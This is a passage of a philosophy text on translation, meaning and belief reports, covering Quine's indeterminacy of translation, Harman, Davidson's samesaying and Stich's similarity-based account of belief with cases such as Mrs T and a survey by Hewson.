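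The account discussed in Field's *Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content* (1994) starts, like Harman's, with the speaker's own language. "The rabbit is asleep" is true if and only if the rabbit is asleep, and we get the right-hand side by removing the quotation marks, which philosophers call disquotation. This doesn't apply directly to Marta's sentence "Królik śpi", since removing the quotation marks would leave an English speaker with a Polish sentence. One solution is to count her sentence as true if and only if a good English translation of it is true. *Are truth and reference quasi-disquotational?* (2003) calls this combination of disquotation and translation "quasi-disquotationalism".

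Harman and Field have different reasons for starting from one's own language. Harman thinks we can't understand a foreign expression until we match it with one of our own, whereas deflationists like Field want to avoid treating truth as a property with a hidden nature that explains other things. But Field needs an independent standard for good translation as much as Harman does. If Marta's sentence has a truth condition only through its translation, having the same truth condition can't be what makes the translation good. Facts about use are the obvious alternative. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, similarly concludes that his version of deflationism requires a use theory of meaning.

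*Are truth and reference quasi-disquotational?* argues that the account fails as a description of our ordinary concept of truth and is at best poorly motivated as a replacement for it. One reason to doubt the description is that when Marta calls a remark true, she doesn't seem to be talking about any particular language. If everyone explains truth by translation into their own language, Marta's notion of truth involves Polish and her reporter's involves English, so they could agree about which remarks are true and still have different notions. The same objection applies to Harman's transcendent notion of meaning. He could reply that he is showing how each of us can come to understand talk of meaning, and that good translations will make the results agree.

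*Against Disquotation* argues that deflationism fails for sentences whose truth depends on context, and when we use falsity to explain why someone's action failed. Suppose Marta takes a carrot to the hutch but the rabbit has escaped. We might say she didn't manage to feed it because her belief was false. A deflationist will say instead that she believed the rabbit was in the hutch and it wasn't, which explains the failure without mentioning falsity. This seems adequate for a single case. But a psychologist who wants to explain why people with false beliefs tend to fail needs a generalisation about many beliefs, and philosophers disagree over whether "false" then serves only to generalise or also picks out something that explains the failures. Field proposed adopting deflationism as a working hypothesis to find out where we need a more substantial notion of truth. *Truth and disquotation*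 (2005) replies that we don't need a disquotational notion of truth, and that the ordinary word "true" doesn't express one.

The translation claim doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Even if the truth or falsity of Marta's beliefs helps explain what she does, we might still need a sentence of our own to say what she believes.

### Understanding a meaning and what makes it so

A more serious objection to Harman is that his argument about N concerns how we come to understand its meaning, not what gives it that meaning. Someone can hear a chemist describe H2O in detail without realising that this is what she drinks every morning, but that doesn't show that the description leaves out a fact about water. Similarly, the two rules may settle that N means "not" even if few readers notice. In fact, the right translation in the Burek example came from the rules alone.

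Harman can accept most of this, since he already thinks that use determines meaning. He also allows that some meaningful expressions have no translation into his language, which would be impossible if having a translation were what made them meaningful. In a later paper, *More on explaining a gap*, he again defends the view that an objective account of an experience can't always by itself let us understand what the experience is like. But he adds that this gap "has no obvious metaphysical implications" and reflects a distinction between objective and subjective understanding. To understand another creature's experience subjectively, we need to know which experience of our own would correspond to it. If we read the argument about N in the same way, translation lets us understand what N means, while the facts about use determine what it means.

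The objection is still a problem for his statement that a purely transcendent approach gives no account of what expressions mean. Someone who knew the rules for N and had an accurate description of how she uses "not" could compare the two and conclude that the words are synonymous. She would need no further fact about N. She would only have to recognize that one of the words described is her own, much as a walker with a complete map of a town still has to find out where on it she is standing.

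Whether a statement of meaning requires translation depends on what we want from it. The rules for N specify its meaning in the way that Soames's ordered pair specifies a proposition, and a theorist who wants only this doesn't need translation. But a person who asks what N means usually wants to be able to think what its users think when they use it. To do that, she needs a word or concept of her own with the same use, and if she doesn't have one she has to acquire it. The argument therefore supports the translation claim for statements of content that are meant to let someone understand a thought.

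## What follows if several translations fit equally well

Harman's account needs a standard for deciding when a foreign expression and one of our own have similar enough uses. If the standard always selected a single translation, "królik" would have a single meaning. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that no standard based on what speakers say and would say can do this. Two manuals for translating a language could each fit all of the speakers' dispositions to talk and still give incompatible translations of many sentences. He thought that no further fact, even one we could never discover, would make one manual right and the other wrong.

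### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter and knows no related language, and Quine called her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether he agrees, so she has to know which of his replies means yes. If he always answers "evet" or "yok", she can repeat his own remarks back to him, and the answer he usually gives is probably his word for "yes".

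In time the linguist finds that the man agrees to "Gavagai?" in just those situations where she would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to it and those that would prompt him to disagree. He chose stimulations, such as patterns of light reaching the eye, rather than objects because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. The linguist's hypothesis that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning is an ordinary empirical one that further tests could refute. She can find the man's word for "not" in a similar way, since it turns short sentences he accepts into sentences he rejects, and vice versa.

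But this matches "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" only as complete one-word sentences. The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or it might name the abstract property of rabbithood. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the man would agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever the word meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

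The linguist can't settle whether to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" or "rabbit part" just by asking a speaker. Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. If he answers yes, a gavagai seems to be the whole animal. But to ask this, she must already have translated some expression of his as "is the same as". If she instead translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", his answer fits rabbit parts equally well. Counting raises the same problem. When only one rabbit is in view, he may report one gavagai, which seems to rule out rabbit parts because a rabbit has many. But his word for "one" could mean something like "one animal's worth of".

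Quine called these decisions analytical hypotheses. The entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that the linguist makes them by dividing what she hears into words and equating these with English expressions. She needs them because speakers can form an unlimited number of sentences, and only a few depend as directly on the surroundings as "Gavagai" does.

Any working linguist would choose "rabbit". Quine thought this choice relied on a maxim, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. He accepted the maxim as a practical guide but denied that it gave the choice an objective basis. He also admitted that he couldn't produce two complete rival manuals for a real language, since this would mean translating the whole language twice.

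### Reference and whole sentences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine came to treat the indeterminacy of reference quite differently from the indeterminacy of whole sentences. He thought he had a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate, which uses a proxy function to pair each object with another. For physical objects, he suggested pairing each one with its complement, which is everything in space and time except that object.

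We can try this on the toy fragment of Marta's Polish by taking "Burek" to refer to the complement of Burek, which is the rest of the universe, and "szczeka" to apply to exactly the complements of things that bark. "Burek szczeka" is then true if and only if the complement of Burek is the complement of something that barks, which is the case exactly when Burek barks. The two changes cancel out, as they would for every other name and verb. If we asked Marta whether she was talking about her dog or about the rest of the universe, we could reinterpret her answer in the same way.

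The claim about whole sentences is stronger, because the rival translations differ in what the whole sentence conveys. Quine called this claim a conjecture in some late works. One argument for it is that two scientific theories might imply all the same observations, in which case it seems that a translator could attribute either one to a foreign physicist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a good translation must also preserve the links between sentences, for example that someone who accepts one sentence is more likely to accept another. Two manuals might preserve these links too and still conflict, but nobody has shown that they could.

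The difference matters a great deal for belief reports. If only reference is indeterminate, the complement manual gives Marta's belief about Burek the same truth condition as the ordinary one. But Quine allowed that two manuals might translate a sentence into English sentences with opposite truth values. In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, Darmstadter pointed out that this is awkward for our ordinary notion of belief. If Marta sincerely accepts a sentence that one manual translates as a truth and another as a falsehood, it is hard to see how her belief could be simply true or false. Quine thought that most belief reports correspond to facts about a person's nervous system. He made an exception for cases like belief in "the essential nobility of man", which can be hard to distinguish from lip service.

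### Numbers as sets

Arithmetic gives us two complete translations to compare, which Quine couldn't provide for a natural language. Mathematicians can translate statements about numbers into statements about sets, starting with the empty set, ∅. In John von Neumann's version, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations* explains, each number is the set of all smaller numbers. In Ernst Zermelo's earlier version, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it.

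| Number | Von Neumann | Zermelo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Von Neumann's 3 has the members 0, 1 and 2, so 1 is a member of 3. Zermelo's 3 has only one member, 2. His 2 is a different set from his 1, since the only member of 2 is {∅} and the only member of 1 is ∅. So 1 is not a member of his 3.

Yet both versions preserve every truth of arithmetic. In each, there is a first number, 0, every number has exactly one successor, different numbers have different successors, and we can reach any number from 0 by repeatedly moving to the next. These features are enough to define addition. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of *n* to *m* gives the successor of *m* + *n*. We can define multiplication similarly. Since the two series match step by step, a sentence of arithmetic is true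 of one if and only if it is true of the other.

But the translations of "less than" have to differ. With von Neumann's sets, we can translate "1 is less than 3" as "1 is a member of 3". With Zermelo's sets, that translation would turn a truth into a falsehood, so we instead translate it as "a chain of membership leads from 1 to 3", which is true because 1 is a member of 2 and 2 is a member of 3. This adjustment is like translating the islander's "is the same as" as "belongs to the same animal as".

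In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded from such examples that numbers are not sets. Someone who wants to keep the translations could say instead that nothing determines which sets the numerals refer to. A mathematician who hasn't already adopted one of the versions would probably find it odd to be asked whether 1 is a member of 3. The example supports the indeterminacy of reference but not the conjecture about whole sentences, because the two translations of an arithmetical sentence always agree in truth value.

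### Harman's parameter

Indeterminacy would affect Harman's two notions of meaning differently. His transcendent notion reaches other languages by translation, so if there are several equally good manuals it needs a parameter P that selects one of them. We would then have to write:

"Królik" meansₜ rabbit in relation to P

If P selected a manual for rabbit parts, "królik" would meanₜ undetached rabbit part. The plain statement that "królik" meansₜ rabbit would be incomplete, like stating that Warsaw is 300 kilometres away without saying from where.

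English speakers normally translate one another by repeating the same words, but Quine thought that a perverse translator could use another manual, attribute bizarre opinions to her neighbour, and still fit everything he is disposed to say. So even the transcendent statement that "rabbit" meansₜ rabbit is true only relative to a translation manual. The immanent statement that "rabbit" meansᵢ rabbit doesn't involve translation, so it isn't relative to a manual. Quine once wrote of "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value". Harman interprets this as the view that our words have an objective immanent meaning but no objective transcendent one.

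This is less reassuring than it may sound, because "'Rabbit' meansᵢ rabbit" is an instance of a schema that holds for any English word, and Marta could state a similar schema for Polish. The schema lets a reporter use the word "rabbit" without first choosing a manual for herself. The translation claim needs this, since a reporter who had to translate her own words before using them would never get started. But the schema doesn't reveal a fact about English speakers that connects their word with rabbits more firmly than Polish speakers' use connects "królik" with them.

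### Charity and its rivals

Perhaps Quine allowed too many translation manuals. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, which Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, calls the entanglement of meanings with beliefs. A translator who knew the speakers' beliefs could work out much of what their words mean, and vice versa, but she starts out knowing neither. Principles of charity help by assuming something about the speakers' beliefs. Quine's version, which maximises agreement with the translator, and Davidson's, which maximises truth, can select different translations.

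Suppose some islanders call a city in south-eastern Australia "Toru" and say it is the country's capital. Everything else they say about the city fits Sydney and Canberra equally well. Their translator wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital. If she translates "Toru" as "Sydney", the islanders agree with her but are mistaken, whereas if she chooses "Canberra", they disagree with her but are right. Quine's principle therefore favours "Sydney" and Davidson's favours "Canberra".

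Grandy requires that the beliefs be reasonable for the people who hold them, so we must ask how the islanders formed their opinion. If they learned it from an atlas, they are probably talking about Canberra. But if all they know about Australia comes from sailors who boasted about Sydney, they could reasonably have come to believe something false about Sydney. It would then be strange to credit them with a true belief about Canberra, a city they have had no contact with. Grandy's principle seems to give the right answer in both cases because it takes into account where the islanders got their information, which the simpler principles leave out.

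None of these principles settles what "gavagai" refers to. If the linguist translates it as "undetached rabbit parts" and adjusts the rest of her manual to fit, her translations are true whenever the usual ones are. She can agree with the speakers just as often, and believing that there are undetached rabbit parts nearby is as reasonable as believing that there is a rabbit.

Lewis proposed a different kind of constraint in the 1980s. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things and don't just group them arbitrarily. Having a certain electric charge, for example, is a highly natural property, while being either a rabbit or a teaspoon is not. On his view, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one on which people's words stand for more natural properties. He thought that how natural a property is doesn't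 depend on us, so this constraint is meant to be more than a translator's preference.

Naturalness works well for ruling out translations that refer to complements. Barking things have a good deal in common, while their complements share little except that each leaves out a barking thing. It is less clear that being a rabbit is more natural than being a rabbit stage, since Lewis himself held that ordinary objects consist of temporal stages. Von Neumann's sets are also not obviously more natural than Zermelo's. And naturalness can't override use. The Polish word "chwast" means "weed", even though weeds have little in common except that people don't want them where they are growing. The constraint therefore removes some of Quine's stranger manuals and probably leaves others.

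### Harman's doubts about indeterminacy

In an essay on language learning, Harman attacked Quine's assumption that meaning depends only on speakers' dispositions to accept or reject sentences. He granted that if this were so, translation would almost certainly be indeterminate. But the only argument he could find for the assumption was his own, from 1969. He had argued that translation can't require people to use their words in similar ways in practice, because any two people talk differently and no translation would then be correct.

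Harman now thought this argument was plainly wrong. No two people have all the same beliefs either, but we still prefer a translation on which foreign speakers' beliefs are more like ours. Similarly, we can prefer a translation on which what they actually say is more like what we actually say. English speakers often mention rabbits and people, and hardly ever mention rabbit stages or people stages. This counts in favour of translating "gavagai" as "rabbit", even if both manuals fit the speakers' dispositions equally well. Harman concluded only that, once we admit this criterion, indeterminacy "no longer seems obviously true".

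Dolan (1967) had already raised a related objection, that indeterminacy doesn't follow from Quine's criteria because they leave out much of the evidence relevant to evaluating a translation manual. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes the middle position that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high.

Quine could reply that Harman's criterion, like the linguist's maxim about short expressions, merely makes foreigners sound like us and reveals no further fact about them. But Harman thinks that translating means finding the closest match between their language and ours, so how closely their talk resembles ours is part of what makes a translation correct. I think this is a good answer to the question of which English word translates "gavagai". It doesn't explain what makes "rabbit" itself refer to rabbits and not to their complements,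 and it won't satisfy someone who thinks there must be a deeper fact about this.

Harman's view has a drawback even if there is always a best translation. A match can be better or worse in several respects, including how simple the manual is and how well it preserves both what speakers would accept and what they actually say. So translating from Polish to English with the best manual might give a different result from going through German, even with the best manual for each step. An English sentence could translate a German one that translates Marta's, without being the right translation of Marta's. This is a problem for the view that a good translation always expresses the same proposition as the original, because if Marta's sentence and the English one both express the same proposition as the German one, they must express the same proposition as each other.

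### Manuals and purposes

Meaning can be relative to a manual without being relative to the interests of whoever chooses the manual. "Królik" meansₜ rabbit in relation to the ordinary manual, whatever anyone wants to do with the translation. Similarly, a town's distance from Warsaw doesn't change when a traveller decides to measure from Kraków. Two linguists may choose different manuals because one wants a short phrasebook and the other wants a list of rabbit parts, but on Quine's view both manuals were acceptable before either of them chose. Their purposes explain which manual they use. In the same way, convenience may explain why a mathematician uses von Neumann's sets, and a researcher's aims may explain why he prefers one of two explanations that fit a neural network equally well.

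Getting from indeterminacy to the interest-relativity claim requires two further assumptions. The first is that an ordinary report such as "Marta believes that there is a rabbit in the garden", which doesn't mention any manual, is correct or incorrect according to some particular manual. The second is that the purposes of the people who make or assess the report help determine which manual that is. Someone could accept indeterminacy and reject either assumption, for instance by holding that a report is correct only if it is correct on every acceptable manual.

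Harman's competing criteria suggest another way correctness could depend on interests, even if there were only one best manual for each purpose. A phrasebook for tourists needs simple translations, while a court interpreter has to preserve exactly what a witness would and would not accept. If such purposes alone determine how much weight each criterion gets, and the correct translation is the one that does best on those weights, then a translation could be correct for the tourist and incorrect for the court. But Harman's argument doesn't establish that purposes set the weights. The weights might be the same for everyone, in which case the tourist's phrasebook would be useful but sometimes wrong.

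## Belief reports as comparisons with the speaker's own beliefs

Stich thought that purposes do set the weights, at least when people report beliefs. If he is right, the translation claim leads to the interest-relativity claim by this argument:

1. Saying what someone believes consists in matching the belief with a sentence of the home language.
2. Few matches are perfect, so a report is correct when the belief is similar enough to the one the reporter would express with that sentence.
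3. Two beliefs can be alike in some respects and different in others. How similar they are overall depends on which respects count and how much.
4. The purposes of those who make or assess the report determine which respects count and how much.
5. So whether a report is correct depends partly on those purposes.

Other judgements of similarity seem to vary in this way. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich asked whether the Soviet Union was more similar to Canada or to Cuba. Canada is the natural answer after a discussion of climate, and Cuba after a discussion of political systems. But this doesn't show that belief reports vary too. Stich's case for the fourth step rests on examples, which depend on his account of what a belief report means.

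### A sentence and a small performance

Stich wanted to describe the ordinary concept of belief without assuming that beliefs exist. He started from the idea that we describe other people's beliefs by relating them to beliefs we might have ourselves. For example, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" is true, as a first approximation, if Andrea has a belief with the same content as the one we would express by saying "Lead floats on mercury".

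Probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we can still report that someone believes it. Stich therefore asks which belief would play the central role in causing us to assert this if our assertion came about in the way most do. Other beliefs contribute too. A person who says that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta may say so partly because she believes that someone has just asked her.

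A further problem is that one sentence can express many beliefs. Charlie is pacing outside a building, and we explain that he believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank. Out of context, the content sentence could be about a riverbank, and about any number of women. But nobody who hears the report in the street would wonder which belief we mean. So the report seems to compare Charlie's belief with a particular utterance in a particular setting rather than with a sentence in the abstract.

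Stich borrowed a way of saying this from Davidson. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, treated "that" as a word for pointing, like the "that" in "The sergeant went like that", which a speaker accompanies with a gesture. On this view, a report of Galileo's words consists of two utterances:

Galileo said that.
The earth moves.

The reporter's first utterance is true if something Galileo said and the reporter's second utterance make Galileo and the reporter "samesayers", meaning roughly that they have said the same thing. So the reporter has to use the words "The earth moves" and not just mention them.

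The proposal also explains why the wording of reports matters. "All cordates are cordates" and "All cordates are renates" are both true, but replacing one with the other changes which utterance "that" refers to, so "John believes that" can change from true to false.

Davidson did not analyse samesaying, but he thought that finding the right words for a report was a problem of translation, even between English speakers. Suppose a man tells us that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. Sooner or later, we should report that he said there was an orange in the refrigerator. Davidson thought that in some such cases nothing decides whether the man has strange beliefs or means something different by his words. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes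 that samesaying is a pragmatic concept, not a semantic one, so it belongs to the study of how people use sentences in context. This fits Stich's view, but it doesn't yet show that the reporter's purposes affect whether a report is correct.

Quine had come closer to saying this in *Word and Object*. He thought that when we report what someone says or believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what would then come naturally to us in our own language. Judging such a report is an "evaluation, relative to special purposes, of an essentially dramatic act", and Quine didn't expect any strict standard for deciding which of two reports is more faithful. Stich combined this with Davidson's proposal. On his account, someone who reports Andrea's belief says that Andrea has a belief and then performs a short skit, uttering the sentence that such a belief would typically produce,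 which the reporter doesn't have to believe.

### From the same content to similar content

So far, the analysis requires Andrea's belief to have the same content as ours. Stich dropped this requirement because of cases like Mrs T's, which he described in the preceding chapter of his book, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs T was a real woman who had worked for his family, although he simplified her history. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her, and in her sixties she still often talked about it. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, and eventually she couldn't say who George Washington was or what a president does. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she herself had died.

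Just about everyone Stich asked said that by then she did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. She had certainly believed it as a young woman, but there seems to be no point in her illness at which she stopped. Stich thought her belief had gradually become less and less like ours. He therefore replaced sameness of content with similarity, so that the report about Andrea amounts to this:

Lead floats on mercury. Andrea is in a belief state similar to the one that would typically lead us to say that.

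Psychologists had been developing similar views of how people sort things into categories. People rate robins as more typical birds than chickens, and they judge that a robin is a bird more quickly than that a chicken is. This is hard to explain if people apply a definition that both animals satisfy, and easier if they compare each animal with remembered examples. Stich treated these findings only as a hint, because none of them was about belief reports.

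Stich described three main respects in which beliefs can be similar, and allowed that there may be others. Two beliefs have causal-pattern similarity if similar perceptions would produce them and if they would combine with other mental states to produce similar inferences and actions. Mrs T doesn't infer that McKinley is dead, because she has forgotten that assassinated people die. But Stich assumed that her reasoning was intact, so she would draw the inference if she regained that belief. Her belief that McKinley was assassinated is therefore still much like ours in causal pattern.

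Two beliefs are ideologically similar to the extent that the people who hold them have similar related beliefs. Mrs T's belief is very different from ours in this respect because she has lost nearly all her related beliefs. We can also compare beliefs one concept at a time. Suppose Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois. They agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of what abstract art is. In a conversation about social class, we might count them as believing the same thing, but not in one about painting.

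Two beliefs have reference similarity if the words the believers would use to express them refer to the same things. Stich's example is Tom, a young American who remembers a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower and has only ever heard him called "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, remembers a few facts about Reginald Angell-James, an invented public figure he has also only heard called "Ike". They remember the same facts, and both say that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. As with Oscar and twin-Oscar, the difference between their beliefs lies outside their heads. Stich reported that most people he asked were inclined to say that Tom and Dick had different beliefs, though a noted psychologist disagreed.

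Pronouns need special treatment on this account too. If we see a bear attack a man, we can say he believes that a bear is attacking him. The belief we would express with "A bear is attacking him" makes us run for help, while the victim's belief makes him curl up and lie still. His belief has a causal pattern like that of the belief we would express with "A bear is attacking me". Stich added a convention that lets such pronouns keep their usual reference while we compare the victim's belief with the one we would express using "me".

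Tense causes a related difficulty for Davidson. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, argues that a correct report has to adjust the tense of the content sentence, which the two separate utterances in Davidson's account don't allow. For example, if Marta said on Monday that her dog was asleep, she was talking about what was then the present. But "The dog was asleep", uttered separately on Friday, is about the past.

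### Mrs T, Alice and Peter

Stich then imagined Mrs T, near the end of her life, in a cruel experiment. She sees her husband in a chair, screaming as if from electric shocks. The experimenter tells her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated and the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich found it almost impossible to resist saying that she did this because she believed that McKinley was assassinated, even though her memory is no better than in the earlier conversation. In his view, our judgement changes because we now care about what her belief leads her to do rather than what else she knows.

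Alice is a child who can repeat Einstein's equation but knows almost no physics. Two quiz show producers want her to win a small sum but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals for the grand prize. The other, who has interviewed her, objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right because the producers care only about what she would answer. If she had to solve a problem with the equation instead, we would be inclined to deny that she believes it.

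Peter is a shop clerk with severe red-green colour blindness, though he doesn't know it. While sorting Christmas decorations by colour, he examines a bright green ball and puts it in the box for red ones. A colleague says, "Peter, you can't really believe that ball is red." Stich thought this remark quite appropriate. Later Peter becomes a night watchman at a chemical factory, where he is told to pull the red lever if an alarm sounds. On his first night the alarm goes off. A pile of papers hides the red lever, so he pulls a large green one, with disastrous results. It seems natural to say that he believed the lever was red. Both reports compare Peter's belief with the speaker's by its causal pattern, but the first story draws attention to how he perceives colours and the second to how he reasons from a belief about colour.

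A critic can explain some of these judgements without mentioning purposes. Perhaps Mrs T believes only that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true, as a student might accept a sentence in a textbook without understanding it. That belief could be enough to make her press the red button, and a similar one would win Alice her prize. "She believes that McKinley was assassinated" would then be short for a longer report. This explanation works less well for Peter, who understands the instruction to pull the red lever. But Peter's two stories concern different beliefs, one about a ball and one about a lever, and his colleague may just be expressing astonishment. Mrs T's case is the better test of whether the correct report of a single belief can change with our purposes, provided we can rule out the explanation about sentences.

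### How weights can reverse a verdict

Stich expected a detailed account to compare beliefs feature by feature, along the lines of a measure that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1977. If *A* is the set of features of one thing, *a*, and *B* is the set of features of another, *b*, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

*A* ∩ *B* contains the features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. The nonnegative numbers θ, α and β determine how much each term counts.

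For example, let *a* be Alice's belief that E = mc² and *b* a physicist's. They differ mostly in features that the physicist's belief has and Alice's lacks, such as connections with beliefs about mass and the speed of light. These features belong to the last term, so Alice's belief counts as similar to the physicist's if β is small but not if β is large.

Stich wanted a version in which the context could also give one sort of feature more weight than another. He left the details to people who build computer simulations of thinking. A simpler formula shows how changing the weights could reverse a verdict. We score two beliefs from 0 to 1 in each of the three respects, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. The weights sum to 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

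| Respect | Similarity of Mrs T's belief to ours | Weights when we ask what she remembers | Weights when we explain why she pressed the red button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ideological | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.33** | **0.81** |

In the first context, the sum is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.33. In the second, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.81. Suppose a report is correct when the sum is at least 0.6. Then the report that Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated is incorrect in the first context and correct in the second.

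Since the weights add up to 1, the sum lies between the lowest score and the highest. If someone's belief scores 0.9 in every respect, the sum is 0.9 whatever the weights. With a fixed threshold, purposes can therefore reverse a verdict only when some scores are above the threshold and others below it. This explains why most everyday reports about people like us seem to be simply true or false, and why no purpose makes it correct to say that Marta believes the moon is made of iron. None of her beliefs is similar enough to that one in any respect.

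An opponent might propose giving the three respects equal weight in every context. With these invented scores, Mrs T would get exactly 0.6. The opponent would also have to explain why equal weights are correct. Stich's own view doesn't fit the formula perfectly, because the formula lets a high score in one respect make up for a very low score in another. He thought that two beliefs must be at least roughly similar in causal pattern before we consider anything else.

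### Degree and vagueness

Similarity comes in degrees, but it may seem that Mrs T either believes that McKinley was assassinated or doesn't. (Her confidence would be a separate matter.) Stich replied that grammar misleads us here. English has a comparative form for "tall" but not for "cup" or "couch", so being a couch may not seem to come in degrees. Yet we can imagine a row of objects that begins with an obvious couch and gradually becomes less couch-like, with no natural place to draw a line. The stages of Mrs T's illness form a similar series. This seems a good defence of the second step of the argument, but it doesn't support the fourth, because being a couch can be a matter of degree without depending on what anyone wants a couch for.

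Critics also objected that reports of similarity would be vague, whereas some belief reports are so precise that changing one word makes them false. Stich answered with two remarks about paintings, one loose and one precise. A visitor to the National Gallery casually says that a portrait by Velázquez is very similar to one by Rembrandt. The remark would still be true if Rembrandt had left out his sitter's earrings. In the gallery's laboratory, an expert examining the Rembrandt and a forgery of it under a microscope says that they are very similar. She wouldn't have said so if the forger had left out the earrings.

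Belief reports can be just as strict when they concern someone who speaks our language and we want to know exactly which sentences that person would accept. Philosophers usually discuss John's belief about cordates this way. When the report is about a child or someone from a very different culture, small changes of wording tend to matter less. So context can change how similar a belief has to be, even if the weights stay the same.

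### An experiment on ordinary judgements

Stich based his examples on his own reactions and those of people he asked informally. In *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* (Cognitive Science Society, 1994), Hewson tested his claim that people usually count beliefs about different things as different, even when their causal patterns are the same. She called this a broad concept of belief, as opposed to a narrow one based only on what is inside the head. Stich had used the claim to argue that the ordinary concept of belief has no place in a mature science of the mind.

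Hewson recruited 15 psychology students and 135 people who replied to an email appeal. Each read the Ike story, about Tom and Dick, and a story about twins, and said whether two characters in each story had the same belief. One version of the Ike story was Stich's own, which emphasises the differences between the two politicians, and the other emphasised their similarities. In the story about twins, one woman sees Jim and mistakes him for his brother Sam, while another woman sees Sam. Both think "there goes Sam". In one version, both women know Sam and normally use the name for him. In the other, the woman who sees Sam has never heard of him and knows Jim by the name "Sam".

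Some participants simply had to say whether the beliefs were the same. Others had to imagine that they were scientists who wanted to use beliefs to predict behaviour. Hewson counted an answer as ambiguous if it was not clearly "same" or "different".

| Story | Question | Same | Different | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, differences emphasised | No purpose stated | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Ike, differences emphasised | To predict behaviour | 39% | 26% | 35% |
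| Ike, similarities emphasised | No purpose stated | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Ike, similarities emphasised | To predict behaviour | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | No purpose stated | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | To predict behaviour | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Twins, only one woman knows Sam | No purpose stated | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Twins, only one woman knows Sam | To predict behaviour | 34% | 32% | 34% |

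People split almost evenly between "same" and "different" on Stich's own story, so he was wrong to expect most people to say "different". Hewson went further and concluded that ordinary judgements favour a narrow concept of belief. In three of the eight conditions, significantly more people answered "same" than either of the other options, and "different" was never the most common answer.

Two of those three conditions don't support her conclusion very well, because both women in them know Sam. Hewson took a belief to be about whatever immediately caused it, so she counted the mistaken woman's belief as a belief about Jim. Stich compares what the believers' words refer to, and both women use "Sam" for Sam, so on his account we should expect the answer "same". When only one of them used the name for Sam, the proportion answering "same" fell from 69% to 44%, and from 67% to 34% when the question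 was about predicting behaviour. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, which suggests that people take reference into account.

Many of those who said that Tom and Dick had different beliefs did not mention that there were two Ikes. They said, for instance, that men from such different cultures would have different ideas about golf. Others said they couldn't answer without knowing what else the two men believed. These answers are evidence against Stich's explanation of this example, but they fit his view that people compare the beliefs surrounding a belief.

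The result most relevant to the fourth step of the argument is that stating a purpose had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against Stich. On average, fewer than 40 people read each combination of story version and question, and the study compared only one purpose with none. Readers given no purpose may have been thinking about predicting behaviour anyway. Hewson also did not test the cases of Mrs T, Alice and Peter, in which Stich thought a change of interest made the difference. A more direct test would be to describe Mrs T's condition to everyone in the same words, give different groups different reasons for wanting to know about her, and ask everyone whether she believes that McKinley was assassinated.

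## Whether the report or the content depends on interests

If people's verdicts on Mrs T did change with their reasons for asking, that would support Stich, but it wouldn't show what had changed. Take Alice, the child who can repeat Einstein's equation. A quiz show producer who wants to know what she would answer says she believes that E = mc². Her physics teacher, who has just watched her fail to use the equation in a simple problem, says she doesn't. Both could be right in at least three ways.

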